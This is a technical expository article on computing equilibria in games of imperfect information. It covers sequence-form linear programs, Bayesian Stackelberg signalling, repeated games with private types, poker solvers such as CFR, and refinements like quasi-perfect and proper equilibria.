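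Restricting the compact program to deterministic plans forces every weight to be 0 or 1, which turns it into an integer program. Hansen and colleagues show that chance moves cause the difficulty. When a game has perfect recall and no chance moves, their algorithm finds the best deterministic plan in time proportional to the size of the tree.

### Interests that are not opposed

Let A be player 1's payoff matrix and B player 2's. In a zero-sum game B = −A, so whatever player 2 does to maximise their own payoff also minimises player 1's. This allowed the dual of player 2's problem to merge with player 1's maximisation. When B is some other matrix, the two problems no longer merge, and an equilibrium has to satisfy the conditions for both players' best responses together:

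```
Ex = e,  x ≥ 0,   Eᵀu ≥ Ay,    xᵀ(Eᵀu − Ay) = 0
Fy = f,  y ≥ 0,   Fᵀw ≥ Bᵀx,   yᵀ(Fᵀw − Bᵀx) = 0
```

The last equation in each line is a complementarity condition. It requires each sequence to have weight zero unless it earns as much as the best alternative. These two equations contain the products xᵀAy and xᵀBy, so the system is a linear complementarity problem rather than a linear program. Adding them gives

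eᵀu + fᵀw = xᵀ(A + B)y.

In a zero-sum game the right-hand side is zero, and this linear equation can replace both conditions.

Howson and Rosenthal (1974) had already treated private types this way for games with one move per player. They made each type a separate player who plays against every type of the opponent, with payoffs weighted by the probability that the two types meet. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel (1996) extended the approach to game trees by combining the sequence form with Carlton Lemke's algorithm. The resulting problem is about as small as the compact program, but no known algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. Hansen and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class whose problems always have a solution but no known fast way to find it.

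A player who cares only about a guaranteed payoff can avoid all this by ignoring B and solving the compact program for A. This still gives a security strategy, but it may be far too cautious against an opponent who has no interest in lowering the player's payoff.

In another type of solution, a mediator privately recommends a move at each information set, and the players have no reason to disobey. According to Hansen and colleagues, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges showed that finding such a solution takes polynomial time in two-player games without chance moves, but can be NP-hard in two-player games with chance moves.

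### Committing first against an unknown type

Sometimes one player, the leader, can commit to a mixed strategy that the other player, the follower, learns before moving. This makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because a security strategy already allows for an opponent who knows it. When the game is not zero-sum and the follower has a private type, finding the leader's best commitment is NP-hard.

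*Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, illustrates the problem with an established firm and a start-up. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45, and only the start-up knows which. The established firm can assign its research team to either product or send it on holiday. It earns 1 if the start-up leaves the market and 0 otherwise. A start-up with product 1 leaves if the team works on that product with probability at least 2/3. For product 2, the threshold is 1/2. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the firm can drive out only one type. It does best by driving out the product 1 type, for an expected payoff of 0.55.

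If the leader knew how each type would respond, a linear program could find the leader's best mixed strategy among those that make these responses optimal for the follower. But K types with n moves each can respond in nᴷ combinations, and each combination needs its own program. Duality cannot remove the need to enumerate these combinations because the follower is not minimising the leader's payoff.

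Signals solve the problem. Suppose the leader can send each type a separate message that depends on the move the leader has actually drawn. The message can simply recommend a reply. Let z(s,i,j) be the probability that the leader plays i and recommends j, given type s, and let a and b be the payoffs of the leader and the follower:

```
maximise    sum over s, i and j of q(s)·a(s,i,j)·z(s,i,j)
subject to  sum over j of z(s,i,j) = x(i)                       for every s and i
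            sum over i of [b(s,i,j) − b(s,i,k)]·z(s,i,j) ≥ 0    for every s, j and k
            sum over i of x(i) = 1,  z ≥ 0
```

The second constraint makes obeying the recommendation optimal. All types face the same mixture x, but each has its own recommendations, so the program doesn't need to list combinations of responses.

In the example, the firm assigns the team to each product half the time. When the team is working on product 1, the firm always tells a start-up with product 1 to leave. When the team is working on product 2, it tells that start-up to leave half the time. After this message, the team is working on product 1 with probability 2/3, just enough to make the start-up leave. A start-up with product 2 is always told to leave. The firm earns 0.55 × 3/4 + 0.45 = 0.8625. Xu and colleagues give 0.875, which would be correct if the types were equally likely.

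This scheme requires the firm to learn the start-up's type before sending the message. If the start-up reports its own type, it needs a reason to be honest, and the firm's best result falls to about 0.777. The best policy then includes sending the team on holiday one time in eleven. In zero-sum games, signals don't help the leader, because any information the leader gives away can only help the opponent.

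### No prior for the opponent's type

If player 1 has no prior q for player 2's type, the objective of the linear program is undefined. Player 1 can instead guard against the worst type by letting player 2 choose it. For one round with independent types, let v(s) again be player 1's worst-case expected payoff against type s. The program becomes

```
maximise    z
subject to  z ≤ v(s)    for every type s
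            the constraints of Ponssard and Sorin's one-round program
```

This is still a linear program, with one extra variable and one extra constraint for each type. The same change works for T stages, where it gives the dual game with all payments set to zero. By the minimax theorem, the optimum equals the lowest value of V(p,q) over all q.

In Ponssard and Sorin's example with two types on each side, the top row always pays 0, and player 2's type 2 can make player 1 lose a dollar on the bottom row. To be safe against type 2, player 1 has to play top every time, and therefore earns nothing against type 1 either.

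A less cautious method compares each v(s) with b(s), the value of the game if both players knew that player 2 had type s. The difference b(s) − v(s) is a form of regret, and replacing z ≤ v(s) with z ≤ v(s) − b(s) makes its largest value as small as possible. The program stays linear because each b(s) is a constant from a separate linear program. In the example, b(1) = 3/4 and b(2) = 0. With player 1's own types equally likely, the three approaches give:

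| What player 1 optimises | Guarantee against type 1 | Guarantee against type 2 | Average if type 1 has probability 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, with the prior 3/4 | 3/4 | −3/4 | 3/8 |
| Worst payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst regret | 3/8 | −3/8 | 3/16 |

Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study this choice in games of capture the flag, where one team knows where its flag is and the other has only a rough prior. The informed team might exploit that prior by placing the flag where the searchers least expect it. Aggarwal and How consider it overcautious to plan for the worst location, because the searchers then concentrate on the hardest case, however unlikely. As a compromise, they use the prior only to identify which locations are rare, and minimise the worst regret over the others. Computing an equilibrium based on this idea is harder than solving the program above,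 and they approximate it with a program that contains products of variables.

Player 1 may also know that the prior lies within some range. If linear inequalities describe the range, a small linear program finds the worst prior, and taking its dual again gives a single maximisation. In the example, knowing only that type 1 has probability between 0.6 and 0.8 raises the guaranteed average from 0 to 0.15.

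None of this helps if the players hold different priors and each maximises their own expected payoff. Their expected payoffs then no longer sum to zero, so finding an equilibrium is a complementarity problem.

### Infinitely many types

A type such as a cost or a distance can take any value in an interval. Player 1's strategy is then a function on that interval, and the linear program has infinitely many variables and constraints. The usual remedy is to divide the interval into cells and treat each cell as one type. If the types are independent and moving within a cell never changes a payoff by more than ε, the strategy for the finite game guarantees a payoff within 2ε of the original game's value, because the strategy's guarantee and the computed value can each be off by up to ε. But if a type consists of d numbers, each divided into ten cells, the finite game has 10ᵈ types.

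In poker, payoffs jump when one hand overtakes another, so this bound does not apply directly. A model that goes back to von Neumann keeps the betting of the High–Low game but gives each player a hand drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the higher hand wins. Player 1's best strategy is to bet with hands below 0.1 or above 0.7, and player 2's is to call with hands above 0.4. The value of the game is 1/10. Dividing each player's hands into ten equal cells happens to give this value exactly, because all three thresholds fall on cell boundaries.

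One could also restrict the players to threshold strategies from the start. This leaves only three unknowns, but the expected payoff contains squares and products of the thresholds, so this problem is not a linear program.

### Repetition without end

Discounting makes payoffs in the distant future unimportant, so a program with finitely many stages can approximate a game that never ends. If the payoff is the long-run average, the payoffs from any finite number of opening stages don't affect it, so cutting the game off no longer gives a valid approximation.

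Aumann and Maschler still found the value when only player 1 knows the type. Let w(p) be the value of a single round with prior p if player 1 has to ignore the type. The long-run value per round is then f(p), where f is the lowest concave function on or above w. Player 1 achieves it by revealing some information about the type at the start, which does not lower the long-run average payoff, and ignoring the type from then on.

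In the earlier prize game with types A and B, w(p) = 4p(1 − p). This function is concave, so player 1 should reveal nothing. The value per stage is 2 for one stage, 3/2 for two and 4/3 for three. In the endless game it falls to 1, which player 1 could get without knowing the type. By contrast, in Ponssard and Sorin's example where only player 1 has a private type, the long-run value per stage is 3/4, the same as for a single stage.

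*Bayesian Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Persistent State, with Application to Security Games* (Conitzer and Dughmi, 2020) turns this result into algorithms. When chance chooses the type, the paper reduces the endless game to a single round in which the informed player first sends a public signal. When the informed player chooses the type, the endless game is equivalent to a one-round team game, which again raises the difficulties of teammates who cannot share information.

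When both players have types, Aumann and Maschler showed that the endless game may have no value at all. Suppose player 1 has type A or B, player 2 has type C or D, and all four pairs are equally likely. At each stage, player 1 announces their own type and guesses player 2's, while player 2 announces their own type. Both may lie, and neither sees the payoffs, which are as follows:

- Player 1 loses 1 for a false announcement.
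- If player 1 has type A, player 1 also wins 1 whenever player 2's announcement is false.
- If player 1 has type B, player 1 also loses 1 whenever the guess is wrong.

Player 1 can average at least 0 with type A and −1/2 with type B, or −1/4 overall, by always telling the truth and guessing at random. No strategy guarantees more, because a player 2 who knows player 1's strategy can spend the early stages drawing out as much information as possible, then tell the truth to type A and announce at random to type B. Player 1 does even worse by revealing nothing, because half of player 1's own announcements are then false.

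Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 0 by always telling the truth, but no strategy can push it lower. If player 1 knows player 2's strategy, they can first draw out player 2's information, pretending to have the other type for a while if necessary, and then tell the truth. After that, player 1 averages 1/2 as type A and −1/2 as type B if player 2 still hides their type, and 0 as either type if player 2 has revealed it.

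Each player wants the other to reveal their type first, and because the game has no last stage, either can wait indefinitely. The best guarantees remain −1/4 and 0. With a fixed number of stages, the game has a value again, and Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1971 that the values per stage converge as the number of stages grows. But in the endless game, no pair of strategies secures that limit for both players.

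## How are large games with private information solved in practice?

Poker, where the private type is a hand of cards, is the standard test of how far these methods reach.

### Linear programs for poker

In 1995 Koller and Pfeffer built Gala, a system that reads a short formal description of a game, generates the tree with its information sets and solves the sequence-form program. They tried it on Kuhn's poker with larger and larger packs. The sequence form let them solve trees with roughly 20,000 points, compared with a few thousand at most using the table of complete plans. Most of the time went into generating the linear program, which then took less than ten seconds to solve.

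In the eight-card solution, the first player bets fairly often with the 1, less often with the 2, never with the middle cards, and more often again with the high ones. The bets with the 1 and 2 are bluffs, and they result from solving the linear program, with no bluffing rule built in. Koller and Pfeffer noticed that players often treat several hands alike, and suggested grouping the deals into clusters and solving the smaller game. They doubted that they could solve full-scale poker completely.

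In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five public cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. With fixed bet sizes, the game tree has about 10¹⁸ points. In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker* (2003), Billings, Burch and colleagues replaced this tree with several models of about 10⁷ points each. They allowed three bets per round instead of four, left out some betting rounds, and sorted the hands into six or seven buckets, using one strategy for all the hands in a bucket. They replaced the cards still to come with a table of probabilities for moving from one pair of buckets to another. Each large linear program took less than a day to solve and used up to 2 GB of memory.

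The solution is a security strategy for the small game but guarantees nothing in real poker, so Billings and colleagues had to test their simplifications by experiment. Allowing three bets instead of four had little effect, but allowing only two changed the strategies radically. They also reserved one bucket for weak hands that could become strong, such as four cards of the same suit, and most of the bluffs then came from that bucket.

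Their most successful program won 0.057 small bets (the basic betting unit) per hand from its human opponents over about 46,000 hands. It lost 0.048 per hand to Gautam Rao, one of the world's best players, over 7,030 hands, a margin too small to be conclusive. Rao did better after changing his style, and he could look for weaknesses safely because the program never adapted to him.

Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm soon solved a smaller game exactly. In Rhode Island hold'em, each player holds one card, two public cards follow, and there are three rounds of betting. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes. They merged hands only where this could not change the game's value. For example, a private card and the first public card can be dealt in 52 × 51 = 2,652 ways, but only each card's rank and whether the suits match matter, which leaves 325 cases. Merging reduced the linear program from about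 91 million rows and columns to about 1.2 million. An interior-point solver then took nearly eight days and used 25 GB of memory.

### Why exact solvers run out of memory

At every step, an interior-point solver must solve a system of linear equations built from the program's constraints. Even if each constraint contains only a few variables, eliminating one variable links all the others that shared a constraint with it. The solver must store these links, so its working matrix can be far denser than the program. Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen report in *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* that the fastest solvers for these problems needed several orders of magnitude more memory than the game itself.

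A method that needs little more memory than storing the game and its strategies requires made it possible to treat all four rounds of Texas hold'em together. The model had 20 buckets in the first round, 800 in the second, 4,800 in the third and 28,800 in the fourth.

A computer chose the buckets. It first sorted the 2.8 billion possible last-round hands into five groups by their probability of winning. It then described each third-round hand by its chances of ending up in each group, and put hands with similar chances together. This separates a mediocre hand from one that will probably become either very good or worthless, even if both win equally often. The resulting program beat seven earlier ones by statistically significant margins.

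Many later poker models save more space by assigning hands to buckets in one round without regard to their buckets in earlier rounds. The player in the model then forgets how a hand developed, which can be useful information. Forgetting it also violates perfect recall, so the sequence-form theorem no longer applies even to the small game.

### Regret minimisation

In a lecture, Farina presents linear programming and learning as two ways of solving the same max-min problem over the same sets of realisation plans. The learning methods start with any two plans x and y and improve them step by step. The quality of a pair can be measured by its gap:

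```
gap(x, y) = max over x′ of x′ᵀAy  −  min over y′ of xᵀAy′
```

The first term is the most player 1 could earn against y, and the second is what x guarantees. The value of the game lies between them, so if the gap is zero, both plans are security strategies. In the worked example with four branches, the first plan we tried for player 1 guaranteed 12. Player 1 could earn 14 against a player 2 who tosses coins, so the gap was 2. Computing the gap takes two best-response passes over the tree and no linear program.

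Suppose the players play T rounds with plans x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T. Player 1's regret R₁ is the additional total payoff that the best single plan would have earned against the same y₁, …, y_T. Player 2's regret R₂ is defined in the same way. Adding the two regrets cancels the payoffs from the rounds themselves, and what remains is

gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂)/T,

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the plans. If both regrets grow more slowly than T, the averages approach security strategies.

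Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) in 2007. It tracks a separate regret for every move at every information set and chooses moves with probability proportional to their positive regrets, or uniformly if none is positive. The total regret is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, so keeping each of these small keeps the total small.

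In the four-branch example, suppose both players begin by choosing uniformly. For player 1, C contributes 9 and D contributes 8.5, while the mixture contributes 8.75. The regrets are 1/4 for C and −1/4 for D, so player 1 chooses C in the next round. Player 2 switches to s, against which C contributes 6 and D contributes 10. The regrets become 1/4 for C and 15/4 for D, so player 1 next chooses C with probability 1/16. Player 1's choices swing back and forth, but their average approaches the security strategy, which gives C probability 1/3.

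Plans from different rounds must be averaged using their realisation weights. Suppose player 1 holds the 2 in Kuhn's poker. In one round, player 1 passes and plans to answer a bet with a bet. In the next, player 1 bets at once, but would have given up after passing and facing a bet. The average weights of "pass" and "pass, then bet" are both 1/2, so the average plan always answers a bet with a bet after passing. Averaging the move probabilities would make player 1 do so only half the time, because it would count the plan to give up from the second round even though player 1 never passed in that round.

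### First-order methods

Gilpin and colleagues used the excessive gap technique, which comes from Yurii Nesterov's work on convex optimisation. The amount that x guarantees has kinks where player 2's best response jumps from one complete plan to another. The technique adds a small penalty μ·d(y) that favours mixed replies, so the response changes smoothly. It then lowers μ as the plans improve.

With a suitable penalty, the smoothed response can be computed in a single backward pass over the tree, as with an ordinary best response. In the earlier example, s and t contributed 5 and 6.5 to player 1's payoff, so player 2's best response is to play s with certainty. With an entropy penalty, player 2 instead chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(−contribution/μ). The probability of s is then 0.82 at μ = 1 and almost 1 at μ = 0.1.

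Both CFR and the excessive gap technique need the matrix A only for the products Ay and Aᵀx. They never have to factor it, and a program can often calculate these products from the rules without storing A. But their worst-case bounds on the number of steps are weaker than an interior-point solver's:

| Method | How the bound on the gap falls | Steps for one more decimal place |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | in proportion to 1/√T | 100 times as many |
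| Excessive gap technique | in proportion to 1/T | 10 times as many |
| Interior-point | by a constant factor per step | a fixed number more |

The constants also depend on the game, and CFR often converges much faster than its bound suggests. A variant called CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero after each round, so that a move with a bad start can return quickly. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used it to solve two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, the game that Billings and colleagues had shrunk by a factor of 100 billion. They used no approximate buckets. After 1,579 iterations, which took 4,800 processor cores about 69 days, even a perfect opponent could win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the strategy. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets.)

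When players can choose the size of their bets, the game has more than 10¹⁶¹ information sets. Programs for this version compute a rough strategy in advance and then solve the current part of the game in more detail during play. That part isn't a self-contained game, because the hands an opponent is likely to hold there depend on the strategy used earlier. One such program, Libratus, beat leading professionals in 2017. In 2025, Brian Hu Zhang and Sandholm applied related methods to Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can reach. Their program, Obscuro, beat the top-ranked human player.

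### Making the payoff matrix sparser

Linear programming can handle larger games if the payoff matrix has fewer non-zero entries. Suppose each player in a card game has one of n hands, numbered from weakest to strongest, and the stronger hand wins 1 from the weaker. Let xᵢ be the weight with which player 1 reaches the showdown holding hand i. Leaving out chance probabilities, player 1's payoff against hand j is the total weight of all hands stronger than j minus the total weight of all weaker ones, so almost every inequality in the linear program contains almost every xᵢ.

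Now add variables for the running totals gⱼ = xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ + … + xₙ. The payoff against hand j becomes

gⱼ + gⱼ₊₁ − g₁,

and the totals satisfy gⱼ = xⱼ + gⱼ₊₁. Each inequality and each new equation has at most three of these terms. With the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards in Texas hold'em, about 8,000 non-zero entries replace 1.76 million. Real hands can tie, and the two players cannot hold the same card, but similar totals can account for both.

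In 2020, Zhang and Sandholm published a method that looks for such savings in any payoff matrix A. It writes A as Â + UVᵀ, where Â, U and V together have far fewer non-zero entries than A. The linear program can then use extra variables w = Uᵀx and replace Aᵀx with Âᵀx + Vw, without changing the strategies or the value.

Farina and Sandholm explained in 2022 why factoring the payoff matrix works so well for poker. Many betting sequences end with the same comparison of hands and differ only in the size of the pot. The matrix therefore contains many multiples of one smaller table, which only needs to be factored once. Their factorisations were sparser than the earlier ones and orders of magnitude faster to compute. They also speed up first-order methods, because multiplying by a sparser matrix takes less work.

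The linear program is still a good choice when a player needs a very precise solution or has to satisfy extra constraints. In the four-branch example, suppose player 1 may choose C with probability at most 1/4. Adding x(C) ≤ 1/4 to the program lowers the guaranteed payoff from 13 to 12 7/12. A constraint could also limit the combined weight of moves in different branches. Basic CFR can't handle such a limit because it chooses the probabilities at each information set separately.

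### Play after an opponent's mistake

A more precise solution can still contain absurd moves. In a game called Guess-the-Ace, from Miltersen and Sørensen, a dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player 1 can stop, in which case nobody pays anything, or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 2's linear program is, in simplified form,

```
minimise    u
subject to  u ≥ 0                                        (stop)
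            u ≥ −(1000/52)·y(ace) − (51000/52)·y(other)  (offer)
            y(ace) + y(other) = 1,  y ≥ 0
```

The value is 0, because player 1 should stop. At u = 0, the second inequality holds for every y, so every guess is optimal in the program. When Miltersen and Sørensen solved the game with the software package Gambit, it returned y(ace) = 1, which wins once in 52 times. This is a valid security strategy, but it forgoes almost all of what player 2 could gain when player 1 mistakenly fails to stop.

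Koller and Pfeffer had already noticed the problem. In a remark quoted in *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007), they imagine a player who is sure of winning $1 when the opponent makes a mistake worth $10,000. A security strategy may ignore the mistake and collect only the $1.

One might require only that a strategy be undominated, meaning that no other strategy is at least as good against every opponent and better against some. Von Stengel and colleagues can find such strategies from the sequence form, even in games that are not zero-sum. This requirement rules out guessing the ace in the game above. But if player 1 may hand over another $1,000 after the guess, guessing the ace becomes undominated, because player 1 might give the second gift only after that guess. By guessing the ace, player 2 would be relying on a future mistake instead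 of using the one player 1 has already made.

Miltersen and Sørensen's repair gives every sequence a minimum weight:

x(σ) ≥ ε^|σ| and y(σ) ≥ ε^|σ|,

where |σ| is the number of moves in σ and ε is a small positive number. Player 1 now has to offer the bet with probability at least ε, so player 2's guess affects the expected payoff. Player 2 does best to guess the ace with the minimum probability ε. As ε goes to zero, the strategy becomes the sensible one, which never guesses the ace.

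The solver has to calculate the move probabilities before setting ε to zero. If a sequence has weight ε and its continuation has weight ε², the continuation has probability ε²/ε = ε, which approaches 0. Setting ε to zero first would leave 0/0. The constraints remain linear for any fixed ε, and the limiting strategy still guarantees the value of the original game.

This limit is a quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own. Requiring every move to have probability at least ε gives a different result. Suppose a player can stop and get 0, or continue to a second choice between 0 and −1,000. Under the ε requirement, the player might choose −1,000 by mistake, so stopping is better. A quasi-perfect strategy may continue, because the player assumes they will choose correctly.

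### How small the mistakes must be

In theory, one can choose an ε small enough to identify the limiting solution and run an ordinary polynomial-time solver. Farina, Gatti and Sandholm found in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games* that the safe value for Leduc poker with five ranks was about 10⁻⁵⁸⁸³. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent this number, and exact arithmetic becomes very slow. Miltersen and Sørensen proposed a version of the simplex algorithm that treats ε as a symbol, but each step must then compare polynomials.

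Farina and colleagues start with a moderate ε instead. They solve the linear program and check whether the set of variables that determines its solution stays optimal for all smaller positive ε. If it doesn't, they halve ε and try again. For five-rank Leduc poker, they could stop at ε = 1/2,560. The table compares how long it takes to find a quasi-perfect equilibrium and an ordinary security strategy.

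| Ranks in Leduc poker | Points in tree | Ordinary program | Symbolic ε | Safe tiny ε | Halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,936 | 0.06 s | 36 min | 37 s | 2.4 s |
| 5 | 9,376 | 0.4 s | over 6 h | 28 min | 7 s |
| 9 | 55,216 | 4.9 s | over 6 h | over 6 h | 52 s |

The repair is therefore practical for games with tens of thousands of points, although in the largest of these it takes about ten times as long as the ordinary program. Full-scale poker is far larger, and Libratus used no such refinement.

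### Mistakes that cost more should be rarer

Quasi-perfect strategies can still waste an advantage. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) gives an example in which player 2 hides a penny heads or tails up, and player 1 wins it by guessing the side. Before the guess, player 2 may also give player 1 a second penny. Player 2 should never do this, so the value of the game is half a penny.

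After a gift, player 1 should still guess at random, which secures an average of 1½ pennies. But a quasi-perfect strategy may be to always guess heads, which secures only 1. With the minimum weights, player 2 gives the gift by mistake equally often with heads and with tails, so player 1 expects the same from either guess. The method doesn't account for the possibility that player 2 might give away one penny and still hide the other cleverly.

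A proper equilibrium deals with this by treating mistakes that lead to large losses as much less likely than those that lead to small ones. Miltersen and Sørensen find one by solving a series of linear programs. The first finds the value of the game, and the second identifies player 2's mistakes. The third keeps player 1's guarantee fixed and maximizes the smallest loss player 2 suffers from any mistake. If some mistakes could make player 2 lose still more, further programs increase those losses in turn.

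In the penny game, let h be the probability that player 1 guesses heads after a gift. Player 2 then loses 1 + h on average with heads and 2 − h with tails, compared with 1/2 without the gift. The smallest cost of the mistake is

min(1 + h, 2 − h) − 1/2,

which is largest at h = 1/2. The number of programs is at most the size of the tree, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

This version of properness compares complete plans, while another compares individual moves and also requires players to allow for their own later mistakes. In 2018, Farina and colleagues listed how to compute the second version efficiently as an open question. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for two-player zero-sum games.
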